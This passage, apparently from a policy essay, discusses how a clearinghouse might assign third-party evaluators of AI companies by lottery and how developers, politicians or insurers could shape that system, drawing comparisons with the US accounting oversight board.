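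A clearinghouse could therefore run two lotteries, one among cleared centers for classified tests and another among private evaluators for everything else. An evaluator checking whether a company followed its own policy must protect the company's trade secrets but doesn't need a security clearance. The cleared centers would still depend on the Defense Department, which sponsors them.

### Who controls the list?

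A developer can't easily influence a properly run lottery, so it would try to influence which evaluators are in it. Suppose three of the 12 evaluators are especially strict, and the clearinghouse drops them for failing a new accreditation rule. Every later draw could still be random, but no developer would get one of those three. The clearinghouse should publish its criteria and its reasons for rejecting anyone, and let rejected evaluators appeal to a court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

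Politicians could capture the clearinghouse too. Compulsory fees give the US accounting board a secure income, but they don't protect its leaders' jobs. Accounting Today's *Audit standards* reports that a new SEC chairman pushed out the board's chair, Erica Williams, in 2025, soon after the board had narrowly escaped abolition. The Trump administration then gave the board new leadership in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the board can collect fees from more than 8,400 companies with almost no limit on its spending. The institute generally favors less regulation, but a board can have too much freedom to spend and still be vulnerable to political pressure.

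Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting's Big Lie* suggests that stock exchanges or insurance companies, rather than a regulator, could assign financial auditors. An insurer has good reason to want an honest audit, because it pays if the auditor misses something. Having insurers assign auditors might work for ordinary AI accidents, but it would work less well for catastrophes too large for the insurance industry to cover, because an insurer has little reason to pay for strict checks on losses it won't bear.
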